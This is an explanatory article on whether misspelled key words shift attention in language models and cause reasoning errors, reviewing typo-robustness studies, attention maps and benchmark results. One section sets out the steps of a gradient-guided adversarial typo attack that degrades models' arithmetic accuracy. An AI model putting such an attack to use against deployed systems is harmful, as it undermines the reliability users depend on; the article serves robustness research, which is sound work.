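# How misspelled key words change attention in language models, and whether that explains reasoning errors

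## What are tokens, attention weights and attention maps?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. These models do well on many tests of reasoning, yet a few mistyped letters can change a right answer to a wrong one, even when a human reader would hardly notice them. Researchers have looked inside the models for the cause, and one candidate is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier parts of a text when processing a later part.

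*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a picture comparing a model's attention over an arithmetic question before and after some typing errors, one of which turned "much" into "muxh". In the original question, attention fell on "much", "increased" and "by 150%". In the misspelled version, it fell on words such as "the house", and the model's reasoning went wrong. Gan and colleagues concluded that the misplaced attention had led to the errors. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what such a picture contains.

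### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these numbers rather than letters or words.

Byte-pair encoding is a widely used method of splitting text into tokens. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a 1994 compression algorithm. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle words outside them. The adapted method let a system build unfamiliar words from smaller known units.

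The procedure starts from single characters. It finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces. In their textbook chapter *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the tiny corpus "set new new renew reset renew" as an example. The most common pair is "n" and "e", which occurs four times, and the next merge joins "ne" to "w". A few merges later, "new" and the space before it become a single token.

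To tokenize fresh text, the program splits each word into characters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. If somebody types "nwe" for "new", the first merge doesn't apply, because it joins an "n" to an "e" directly after it. No later merge applies either, so the misspelling is left as four tokens (the space, "n", "w" and "e"), whereas the correct word was one token.

Real tokenizers have far larger vocabularies, between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens by Jurafsky and Martin's account, and most English words get their own token. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Jiaqian Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with vocabularies of 33,000 tokens (Mistral-7B), 128,000 (Llama-3.1-8B), 152,000 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 256,000 (Gemma-2-9B). "Much" is common enough to be a single token at any of these sizes. "Muxh" is so rare in ordinary text that a tokenizer is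 unlikely to have learned a merge that produces it. The tokenizer instead splits the misspelled word into shorter fragments, perhaps "mu" and "xh", though the split varies between tokenizers.

The fragments add up over a whole question. In one arithmetic problem that Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues examined, neighbouring-key typos lengthened the text from 48 tokens to 63. The question as first written is the clean prompt, and the version with the errors is the corrupted prompt. Zhu and colleagues define fragmentation as the number of new tokens that the edits introduce, divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

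Some typos don't split a word into more tokens. Typing "form" for "from" just replaces one common token with another. Tokenizers tend to split numbers into groups of three digits, so changing "150" to "160" also replaces one ordinary token with another, and nothing in the text marks the new number as a mistake.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token in all later computation. The lookup takes no account of spelling. A human reader sees that "muxh" is nearly "much", but the tokens "mu" and "xh" have different embeddings from "much", and any link between them has to come from what the model has learned about such fragments. Misspellings suit the method less well than the words Sennrich and colleagues designed it for, such as the German "Sonnensystem" (solar system), whose parts, "Sonne" and "System", each carry a meaning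 that helps with the whole. They noted that some of their splits were less useful, and that their translation models coped reasonably well with words split into too many pieces.

### How a model computes attention weights

Most large language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe as the standard architecture for the purpose. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for translation, together with this formula for attention:

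softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

At every token position the model holds a vector, which starts as the token's embedding with some information about word order. The model multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) suggests reading the query literally, as a question about what information the model needs at this position. The model compares the key with queries from other positions. The value is the content that the position supplies when a query matches its key. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked up for all positions, and d is the length of a query or key.

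The model multiplies the query of one position, the query position, with the key of each available position, entry by entry, and adds up the products, so that a good match gives a large sum. It then divides the sum by √d. Vaswani and colleagues explain that the sum has variance d if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With their d of 64, typical scores would be around 8 in size without the division, large enough to push the next step to extremes and make training difficult. Dividing by 8 brings them back to around 1.

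The resulting scores are called logits. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. This gives the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors.

Suppose five tokens are available, and a key word has a logit of 2 while the other four have a logit of 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the word's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4 × 2.72), or about 0.40. Each of the others gets about 0.15. If a misspelling lowers the word's logit to 1, all five tokens are equal and the word's weight drops to 0.20. The weight would also drop to 0.20 if the word kept its logit of 2 and the other four rose to 2. Because weights are shares of a fixed total, a drop in one could mean either that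 the match with that word became worse or that the match with the others became better. Splitting a word into fragments also changes the number of tokens that share the total, which can change the measured weight by itself.

In language models that write from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the logits of later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. The attention weights at positions before a misspelling are therefore the same for the clean and corrupted prompts, and can differ only from the misspelled word onward.

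A head is one such computation, with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer and stacked six layers in each half of their translation model. Later models have many more layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. In the paper's account, attention heads mainly move information from one token's stream to another's. Queries and keys determine which token the information comes from, while values determine what information is moved. The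 paper treats these as separable operations, which matters for misspelled words because a head can take information from the right token and still bring back damaged content.

### What an attention map shows and leaves out

An attention map is a table of attention weights. Each row corresponds to a query position and each column to a token that position can attend to. Every row adds up to 1, and the causal mask sets all weights above the diagonal to zero. For a 48-token question, the mask allows 1,176 weights in a single head to differ from zero. If the same question takes 63 tokens, it allows 2,016. Because the two tables differ in size, comparing them requires first deciding which columns correspond. When a word is split into several tokens, one option is to add up their weights. The sum of weights over a set of tokens is called attention mass.

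Researchers usually draw the table as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger weights, or as a graph with lines between tokens. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes both forms, along with tools that show individual heads and tools that show patterns across all heads and layers.

A model produces one table for each head in each layer. The output half of Vaswani and colleagues' model has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 tables for the text it is writing. Large modern models produce many more. Any single picture shows a selection of these tables or an average over them. To show only one number per word, whoever makes the picture must also choose a query position or average over several. The last token of the question is a natural choice because the model produces the first piece of its answer there, but other positions can also be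 reasonable.

These choices can change what a reader sees. Vaswani and colleagues inspected their own model and found that individual heads had clearly learned to perform different tasks, many of them related to grammar and meaning. Averaging over such heads can hide an important change in one of them, while showing only one head can make a local change look general. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues drew their illustrated example from layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, but their overall measure averages over all attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B combines attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a compressed running memory from token to token and produce no table of attention weights, so an attention map covers only part of what that model does.

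The labels on the columns also become less reliable with depth. In the first layer, the column headed "house" stands for the embedding of "house" and its place in the text. Twenty layers up, it stands for a residual stream to which every layer below has added something, often information from other tokens. Consider the phrase "increased the value of the house by 150%". A head in an early layer can copy information about "increased" into the position of "house", which comes later in the sentence. If a head in a deeper layer then puts a weight of 0.40 on "house" and none on "increased", it may still pick up the fact that the value rose, although its map would suggest that the model had ignored the rise. (The mask does set a limit here. The position of "house" cannot hold anything about "150%", which follows it.)

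Zhao and colleagues report an extensive debate over whether attention weights are suitable as explanations. The weights look like a measure of importance, and Brauwers and Frasincar call each one a direct indication of how important an input is relative to the others.

### The reasoning tests and the causal question

Much of the evidence on misspellings and reasoning comes from standard sets of questions. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. In one that Gan and colleagues use, a bag of 30 beef jerky sticks costs $18.00, the shop takes $3.00 off, and the model must work out the cost of each stick in cents (50). In BoolQ, the model reads a short passage and answers a yes/no question about it.

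Models often answer arithmetic problems using chain-of-thought, writing out intermediate steps before the final result. Gan and colleagues prompt for this with the line "Let's think step by step." When Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 clean GSM8K questions, it got 42% correct with direct answers and 90% with written steps.

Written steps also complicate the study of attention. Every token the model writes adds a row to every table of attention weights, and the later rows cover the model's own steps as well as the question. Gan and colleagues show a problem in which "year" was misspelled as "yar" and "has" as "haas". The model got a person's name wrong in its first step and reversed the relation between this year's figure and last year's in its second. After such a mistake, the model can attend to the right line of its working and still reach a wrong answer.

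It is hard to tell from an attention map whether a shift of attention away from the key words causes a wrong answer or only accompanies it. A misspelling changes embeddings, and the model computes both the keys and the values in the formula from them. New keys give new logits, which change the weights and therefore the map. New values change what the model retrieves, even if the weights stay the same. We should therefore expect some change in the map after almost any misspelling, including those that leave the answer right.

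On the causal reading, the model would have answered correctly if its attention had stayed on the words that mattered. On the alternative reading, the damaged tokens spoil the answer through their content and move the attention as a side effect. Either would produce the before-and-after picture that Gan and colleagues published. An experiment could distinguish them by changing the weights and the content separately, for instance by forcing the attention weights from the clean prompt onto a model that is reading the corrupted one. If misplaced attention alone caused the errors, the model should then recover most of the correct answers it lost.

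## How much do misspellings lower reasoning accuracy?

Typos chosen to be harmful lower a model's accuracy far more than random typos do. Gan and colleagues searched for harmful typos, so their results show how much damage a few typos can do. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues, like most groups since, placed typos at random, so their results are closer to how much careless typing reduces accuracy on average.

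### A search for harmful typos

Gan and colleagues named their search the Adversarial Typo Attack. To compare one typo with another, the search needs a score that works for any question. The score they chose depends on how likely the model is to reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The loss is the negative logarithm of that sentence's probability, so a lower loss means a likelier refusal. Each round of the attack has four steps:

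1. The program computes the gradient of the loss for each word, meaning how steeply the loss would change if the word's embedding shifted slightly, and ranks the words by it.
2. It samples one of the high-ranking words and a letter within it.
3. It applies one of four typing errors there: a neighbouring key, a missing letter, a doubled letter or an extra space.
4. Having made several candidates this way, it runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

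The next round starts from the winning text, and the process repeats until it reaches the edit limit. Text can't change by a tiny amount, so the gradient is only a guide to where a typo might matter, and the fourth step tests the actual typos.

This procedure doesn't check the arithmetic. If the model gives the refusal sentence a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. A typo that raises the probability to one in 100,000 lowers the loss to about 11.5. This counts as an improvement in the search, although the model will still almost certainly attempt an answer. Gan and colleagues assume that typos that make a refusal more likely also tend to make mistakes more likely.

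The approach worked, but its "key words" are the ones that move the model towards a refusal, and the calculation may not need them at all. In a question about a house whose value rose by 150%, "house" could easily rank above "increased", even though the answer would be the same for a boat. The search did select nouns more often than other kinds of word. The typo it used most often was an extra space, which splits a familiar word into two unfamiliar ones.

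On GSM8K, a single edit lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.7% to 38.6%. Eight edits lowered it to 19.2%, less than half its original accuracy. Gan and colleagues also tried random edits for comparison. Averaged over GSM8K and two broader tests, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), four targeted edits lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 11.9 points, while four random ones lowered it by 2.6. Nearly four-fifths of the drop from targeted edits therefore came from how the typos were chosen.

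Computing the gradient requires a model's weights, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-4. Gan and colleagues therefore ran the attack on open models and collected the misspelled questions in a benchmark called R2ATA, which can be used to test other models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% with eight edits. This is evidence that typos chosen to harm one model can also harm another, though a search run on GPT-4 itself might have found worse ones. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

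### Random typos in four open models

Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of edit. Keyboard noise replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key, as in "expkains" for "explains". A character swap, which they call typoswap, exchanges two adjacent characters, as in "meltde" for "melted". Filler insertion adds phrases such as "um" or "you know" at natural pauses. It works as a control because it makes the question longer without damaging any of its words.

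The perturbation rate, r, is the fraction of words edited. The group tested rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Each word selected for keyboard noise or a swap gets one edit. A GSM8K question is about 59 tokens long in one of their samples, probably a little under 50 words, so r = 0.10 means four or five typos per question.

The study tested four open models on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets and repeated each test with three random seeds. The datasets were GSM8K, BoolQ, PIQA, where the model picks the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task, and HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. The standard deviation between seeds was typically below one percentage point, so chance explains little of the main results.

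Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the four on GSM8K, scored 0.845 there on clean prompts. At r = 0.1 it dropped to 0.706 under keyboard noise and to 0.569 under character swaps, but stayed at 0.840 with fillers. Averaging the four models at the same rate gives these figures:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Keyboard noise (points) | Character swap (points) | Filler (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | −9.2 | −7.2 | −0.1 |
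| PIQA | 79.7 | −16.3 | −16.2 | −0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | −13.6 | −14.9 | +0.3 |
| GSM8K | 68.6 | −12.9 | −24.2 | −0.4 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step arithmetic is the most vulnerable task, which is true for character swaps. Keyboard noise at this rate, however, lowers accuracy more on PIQA and HellaSwag than on GSM8K.

At higher misspelling rates, GSM8K accuracy falls furthest, partly because of how each test scores guesses. A model that guesses on PIQA gets about 50% right. At r = 0.30 the four models scored between 45% and 54% there, so their scores had little room to fall further. GSM8K answers are numbers, with no options to choose from, so a model that can't follow the question scores close to zero. Mistral-7B ended at 3.5% under character swaps.

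*LANTERN* (2026), a robustness study of small open models, also suggests that typos don't always reduce accuracy more on harder reasoning tasks. Accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, but there was no clear trend on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, Phi-4's accuracy fell 9.79%, while two smaller models improved slightly.

### Larger models and extended reasoning

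In tests by Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues, misspellings hurt a larger model less but still lowered its accuracy. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, 100 questions from each dataset at r = 0.1. On GSM8K, keyboard noise lowered its accuracy by 1 point and character swaps by 13. On a second sample of 100 questions, the drops were 5 and 16 points. On algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset, accuracy fell from 68% to 62% with keyboard noise, 60% with swaps and 64% with fillers, which are supposed to be harmless. With only 100 questions, none of these three drops is distinguishable from chance.

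They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice, once with its built-in reasoning switched off and once with reasoning effort set to high. The two settings were almost equally accurate on clean prompts, averaging 90.8% and 90.5%. The changes at r = 0.1, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Keyboard noise, reasoning off | Keyboard noise, high effort | Character swap, reasoning off | Character swap, high effort |
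|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

High reasoning effort increased the average accuracy loss from both kinds of typo. This pattern held on three of the four datasets, all except PIQA. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries early mistakes through more steps instead of correcting them.

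The samples are small for comparing these losses. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got 97% on clean GSM8K questions and 82% on swapped ones, with standard errors of 1.7 and 3.8 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points, and the 95% interval for the 15-point loss is about 7 to 23 points. For the 23-point loss with high effort, the interval is about 13 to 33 points. Typos clearly hurt GPT-5.4 on arithmetic in both settings, but the 8-point gap between the two losses has a margin of about 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

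Across the four datasets combined, high effort adds 5.5 points to the average accuracy loss under keyboard noise, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The true margin is probably smaller, because the same questions appear in the clean and corrupted conditions. If typos only made correct answers wrong and never the reverse, the margin would shrink to between 4 and 5 points, just enough to exclude zero. High effort may therefore increase the loss, but 400 questions are too few to establish this.

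Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found the opposite in a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. On 164 GSM8K questions, switching on its thinking mode raised clean accuracy from 78.7% to 88.4% and reduced the loss from neighbouring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8. Their sample is no better suited to measuring such losses, since by the same calculation the 6.8-point loss has a margin of error of about 9 points, and they advise relying on the order of the results rather than the values. They also left all numbers intact, a difference that may matter on arithmetic because reasoning may help a model repair a garbled word more than a garbled number. That wouldn't explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse on HellaSwag when it reasoned.

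Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't settle the question either. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on GSM8K questions. With written steps, its accuracy fell from 90% on clean questions to 86% under keyboard noise and 70% under character swaps. With direct answers, keyboard noise appeared to raise its accuracy from 42% to 50%. There is no good reason to think typos help with arithmetic, so this gain is a fair indication of how much a score on 100 questions can vary by chance.

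### Similar numbers of typos, very different losses

Random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy slightly in one paper and much more in the other. Gan and colleagues found that four random edits lowered it by 2.6 points on average. In the tests by Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues, Mistral-7B started at 39.7% on GSM8K. At r = 0.05, about two words per question, it fell to 32.9% with keyboard noise and 27.1% with character swaps. At r = 0.1, it fell to 27.6% with keyboard noise and 20.1% with character swaps. Those four or five random swaps left accuracy almost as low as eight carefully chosen edits did in Gan and colleagues' paper.

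Averaging accounts for some of this. The 2.6 points are an average over three benchmarks, and Gan and colleagues' figure includes multiple-choice questions, where a confused model can still guess. The types of error also differ. Two of Gan and colleagues' four types, doubled letters and extra spaces, keep every original letter in place, and such errors seem to be mild. Hu and colleagues measured a loss on GSM8K of only 0.6 points from doubled letters and 1.3 from pressing an extra key along with the right one.

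Their study also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results on which kind of typo does more harm. They tested five open models, including the same Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B models, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and all 164 from a sixth, using five seeds. Neighbouring-key errors lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 4.2 points and swapped letters by 1.9, whereas Zhu and colleagues found swaps much more harmful than neighbouring-key errors.

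Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, also report small losses. They mixed four kinds of typo (insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps) using MulTypo, a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, had built to imitate human typing. The GSM8K results line up as follows:

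| Study | Models | Typos | Can typos hit numbers? | Loss on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Four open models, average | Keyboard noise, r = 0.1 | Yes | 12.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Four open models, average | Character swap, r = 0.1 | Yes | 24.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Five open models, average | Neighbouring key | No | 4.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Five open models, average | Swapped letters | No | 1.9 |
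| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Mixed, rate 0.1 | No | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed, rate 0.1 | No | 2.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mixed, rate 0.1 | No | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Mixed, rate 0.1 | No | 1.3 |

The treatment of numbers can't be the whole explanation, although it is the most obvious one, since a swap that turns "18" into "81" changes the problem itself. Random typos still lowered the accuracy of the four models of Zhu and colleagues by between 13 and 17 points on PIQA and HellaSwag, which depend much less on numbers. On the two multiple-choice tests that Hu and colleagues used, neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 4.1 points.

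The way a program generates typos also affects how much accuracy falls. Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues based their generator, MulTypo, on studies of how people type. It more often alters longer words and later positions in a word, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its misspelled English sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 from a naive program that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard. The researchers then tested one Gemma model with both kinds of typo on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. At a typo rate of 10%, the model scored 53.8% with MulTypo's errors and 46.9% with the naive ones. At 70%, it scored 38.8% and 12.0%. They guess that models have learned to handle realistic typos from examples in their training text.

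Results also differ within the work of Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues, who tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with character swaps at r = 0.1 in several separate experiments. Accuracy fell by 27.8 points in the main results, by 34 and 14 points in two experiments with 100 questions each, and by only 1.2 points in one with 500 questions. Sampling error could explain a few points of difference, but not the gap between 1.2 and 27.8. Zhu and colleagues mention that some of their experiments used different subsets of questions and different prompt templates. Such details can evidently matter as much as the typos, so I would not treat any single figure from these papers as the general effect of a misspelling on accuracy.

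When Hu and colleagues ran the same questions twice without typos, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, even though the models always chose the most likely next token. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processed batches of questions caused these switches. A study that counts the answers that went wrong after a typo was added will therefore include some that would have changed anyway.

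They also varied the share of words that contained errors. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words had an error and then fell, with losses on GSM8K of 30.5 and 39.7 points once every word had one. Edits did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice the harm of one edit in each of 50%. Their fillers did more harm than those of Zhu and colleagues, lowering GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points, but each question had around nine added.

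Misspellings may also remove information needed to answer a question, in which case a wrong answer isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Members of Liu and colleagues' team compared 45 prompts from six benchmarks with their misspelled versions. They judged that both the meaning and the key information survived in 88.3% of prompts at a typo rate of 0.1, and in 63.3% at a rate of 0.7. GPT-5.2 still answered 91.0% of GSM8K questions correctly at the higher rate, down from 96.8%. Either the arithmetic questions survive typos better than the average prompt, or the model could recover more than the raters thought possible. With the same typos, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to 58.1%.

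### Other languages and other keyboards

Misspellings probably lower accuracy least in English. Raoyuan Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, in up to 12 languages. They averaged the instruction-tuned models' scores over tasks ranging from arithmetic to translation. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their typo-free score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models gained 2.0% in English but lost 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Models generally did better in languages that use the Latin alphabet, and Russian scores fell despite plentiful training text in Russian.

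Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. Gemma's drop shrank from 9.9% in the smallest model to 3.7% in the largest, but Qwen showed no such trend. More worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled questions. Typos also lowered accuracy in a test of three Qwen models on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with 60 problems in each of five languages.

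A single typo can do more damage in some writing systems because software converts the keystrokes into text. For example, people often type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. Someone who means to type "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" gets a nonsensical string with a stray "k" at the end. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this conversion and tested eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters. Swapped and replaced keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy. Picking the wrong word among several with the same pronunciation lowered it much less, perhaps because the result is still an ordinary word.

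Korean letters combine into syllable blocks, so a wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or break the block into loose letters. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied such errors to 35,030 exam questions. Accuracy fell steadily as errors increased, by up to 10.0 points when a quarter of the syllables contained errors. Swapping letters lowered accuracy more for the larger of two models from the same family. Deleting the spaces between words, which makes Korean awkward for people to read, had almost no effect. The models could use only eight tokens to answer, so the test measures understanding of the question more than extended reasoning.

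Zhu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on elementary arithmetic problems in Chinese fell from 94% to 64% under "keyboard" errors. Those errors replaced a character with its neighbour in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. People generally type Chinese by sound, so typing slips wouldn't produce such errors, and the 30-point loss is little guide to the effect of real typos.

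Tests of the strongest recent models are scarce. Lee and Lee found the same decline in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and in Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model than those in their main experiment. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal multiple-choice questions, and found that the loss of accuracy differed enough among three models that their ranking might change. GPT-5.4 is the most capable model in any of these studies, and the leading laboratories have released stronger ones since. Hu and colleagues caution against applying the losses they measured in small open models to a current commercial assistant.

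## Where does attention go after a key word is misspelled?

In Gan and colleagues' attention map of the question about the house, "much" received far less attention after the attack turned it into "muxh". They say that "increased" and "by 150%" lost their attention entirely, while irrelevant words such as "the house" gained attention. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a token that the mask allows, so "entirely" must mean that the weights became too small to show in the map's shading.

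After adjusting for how common each word is, Gan and colleagues found that "much" was among the words the attack edited most in GSM8K, along with "many", "people", "each" and "total". The calculation hardly depends on "much", but it requires "increased" and "by 150%", so the loss of attention to those words is more worrying.

### One row of weights from the last layer

Gan and colleagues drew the map by averaging the attention tables from the model's last layer over 16 heads and keeping the row for the last token of the user's input. The map therefore shows one row of weights for the clean question and one for the corrupted question.

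They don't name the model in the caption or in their discussion of the map, but it is probably Gemma-7B, because the map averages 16 heads. Google's technical report *Gemma* (2024) lists 16 heads per layer for Gemma-7B and 8 for the smaller Gemma-2B. Mistral-7B, whose faulty reasoning they quote elsewhere, has 32 per layer, as does Llama-2-7B, according to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024). Gemma-7B has 28 layers, so it computes 448 attention tables for every text, and the map averages 16 of them.

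The choice of layer and position limits what the map can explain. The information a last-layer head brings to the last input token can directly affect only the first token of the reply. Heads at later positions read the residual stream before the last layer adds its output, so they never receive that information. When a model reasons step by step, its reply often starts with a name or a word like "First", and it uses the 150% only some sentences later, when it writes out the multiplication. The map doesn't show the attention weights at that point. The weights it does show could have caused a mistake in a later step only by changing the first token of the reply. They may still reflect problems in lower layers, which the map leaves out.

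In problems like this one, "how much" usually comes in the closing question, after the facts. If it did here, and if the attack made no earlier typos, then the causal mask kept the keys for "increased", "the house" and "by 150%" identical in both versions. Within a single head, a new fragment at the end of the text would then scale down the weights of all three by the same factor, which could not by itself move attention from "increased" to "the house". Such a move suggests that the query at the last token had changed.

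### Maps of sensitivity in *PromptRobust*

A year earlier, *PromptRobust* (Kaijie Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) included maps of a model's focus before and after a prompt was misspelled. Its attacks alter only the instruction, such as a request to classify a text as positive or negative, and leave the sample, which is the text to classify, unchanged. In one example, DeepWordBug, an existing program that adds typos, changed "Determine" to "Qetermine". The focus moved from "awful" in the sample to "Qetermine" in the instruction. The model replied "None of the above choices", although the task was to pick a sentiment.

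What they call attention is not an attention weight. Their main method, Attention by Gradient, measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each word, where the loss is low if the model gives the right label a high probability. It has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token.
2. Add up the gradients of all tokens that belong to the same word, and take the length of the resulting vector, ‖g‖.
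3. Rescale the lengths so that they run from 0 to 1, using s = (‖g‖ − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest lengths in the input.

Kaijie Zhu and colleagues' second method, Attention by Deletion, removes a word, runs the model again and records how much the loss rises or falls, then rescales the results as in the first method. Neither method uses the attention tables. The researchers found that the two methods gave similar results, and their published maps use the gradient method.

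The rescaling makes these maps easy to misread. The most sensitive word always scores 1 and the least sensitive always scores 0, whatever the actual gradients are. For example, if the gradient has length 4 at "awful", 2 at "Determine" and 0 at some unimportant word, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If a typo changes "Determine" to "Qetermine" and raises the gradient length there to 16, but leaves the other gradients unchanged, "Qetermine" scores 1 and "awful" drops to 0.25. The map then makes "awful" look less important, even though the loss is as sensitive to it as before.

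A high score for "Qetermine" means that a small change to its embedding would change the loss greatly. A misspelled word is likely to score high if correcting it would restore the right answer, even if the attention weights on it have not increased. There is also some risk of circularity, because programs that attack a model without access to its weights commonly use the deletion test to choose which words to corrupt. A word chosen this way is likely to score high on a sensitivity map even when spelled correctly.

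Other examples in the paper involve no misspelled words. In one, the random string "LKF0FZxMZ4" at the end of the instruction drew focus away from "good" in the sample. In another, a program replaced words in the instruction with similar ones, and focus moved to the instruction from the sample, where "lazy" showed the sentiment. Such replacements lowered scores by about a third on average across 13 datasets, compared with about a fifth for typos. Since the replacements are ordinary words, a shift of focus towards altered text can't be specific to misspelling.

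Kaijie Zhu and colleagues selected these examples because the model answered correctly with the clean instruction and wrongly with the altered one. They also show cases where the altered instruction helped, such as one where adding "and true is true" increased the focus on the label "not_entailment" (meaning that one sentence doesn't follow from another) and the model corrected an earlier mistake. A few maps chosen by outcome can illustrate a failure, but they can't show how often the same shift occurs when the model answers correctly.

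### Diversion ratios in four models

Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues measured actual attention weights, and did so over whole sets of questions. Their diversion ratio is the fraction of attention mass that falls on corrupted tokens, averaged over all of a model's attention layers. A ratio of 0.10 means that a tenth of the attention goes to the misspelled words and nine tenths to everything else. These are their results:

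| Model | Typo | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Keyboard noise | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character swap | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.148 | 0.172 |
| Mistral-7B | Keyboard noise | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.176 |
| Mistral-7B | Character swap | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.211 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Keyboard noise | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.215 | 0.256 |
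| Gemma-2-9B | Character swap | 0.118 | 0.186 | 0.263 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Keyboard noise | 0.146 | 0.241 | 0.367 | 0.448 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Character swap | 0.190 | 0.307 | 0.451 | 0.527 |

With fillers, the ratio stayed below 0.025 in every model and at every rate. Character swaps gave higher ratios than keyboard noise throughout, by about 30% at r = 0.1.

The ratio grows more slowly than the number of typos. From r = 0.05 to r = 0.30, the number of misspelled words rises sixfold, but the ratio for character swaps less than triples in all four models. Each misspelled word therefore gets less than half as much attention at the highest rate as at the lowest. This is unsurprising, since the misspelled words all draw on the same fixed total of attention.

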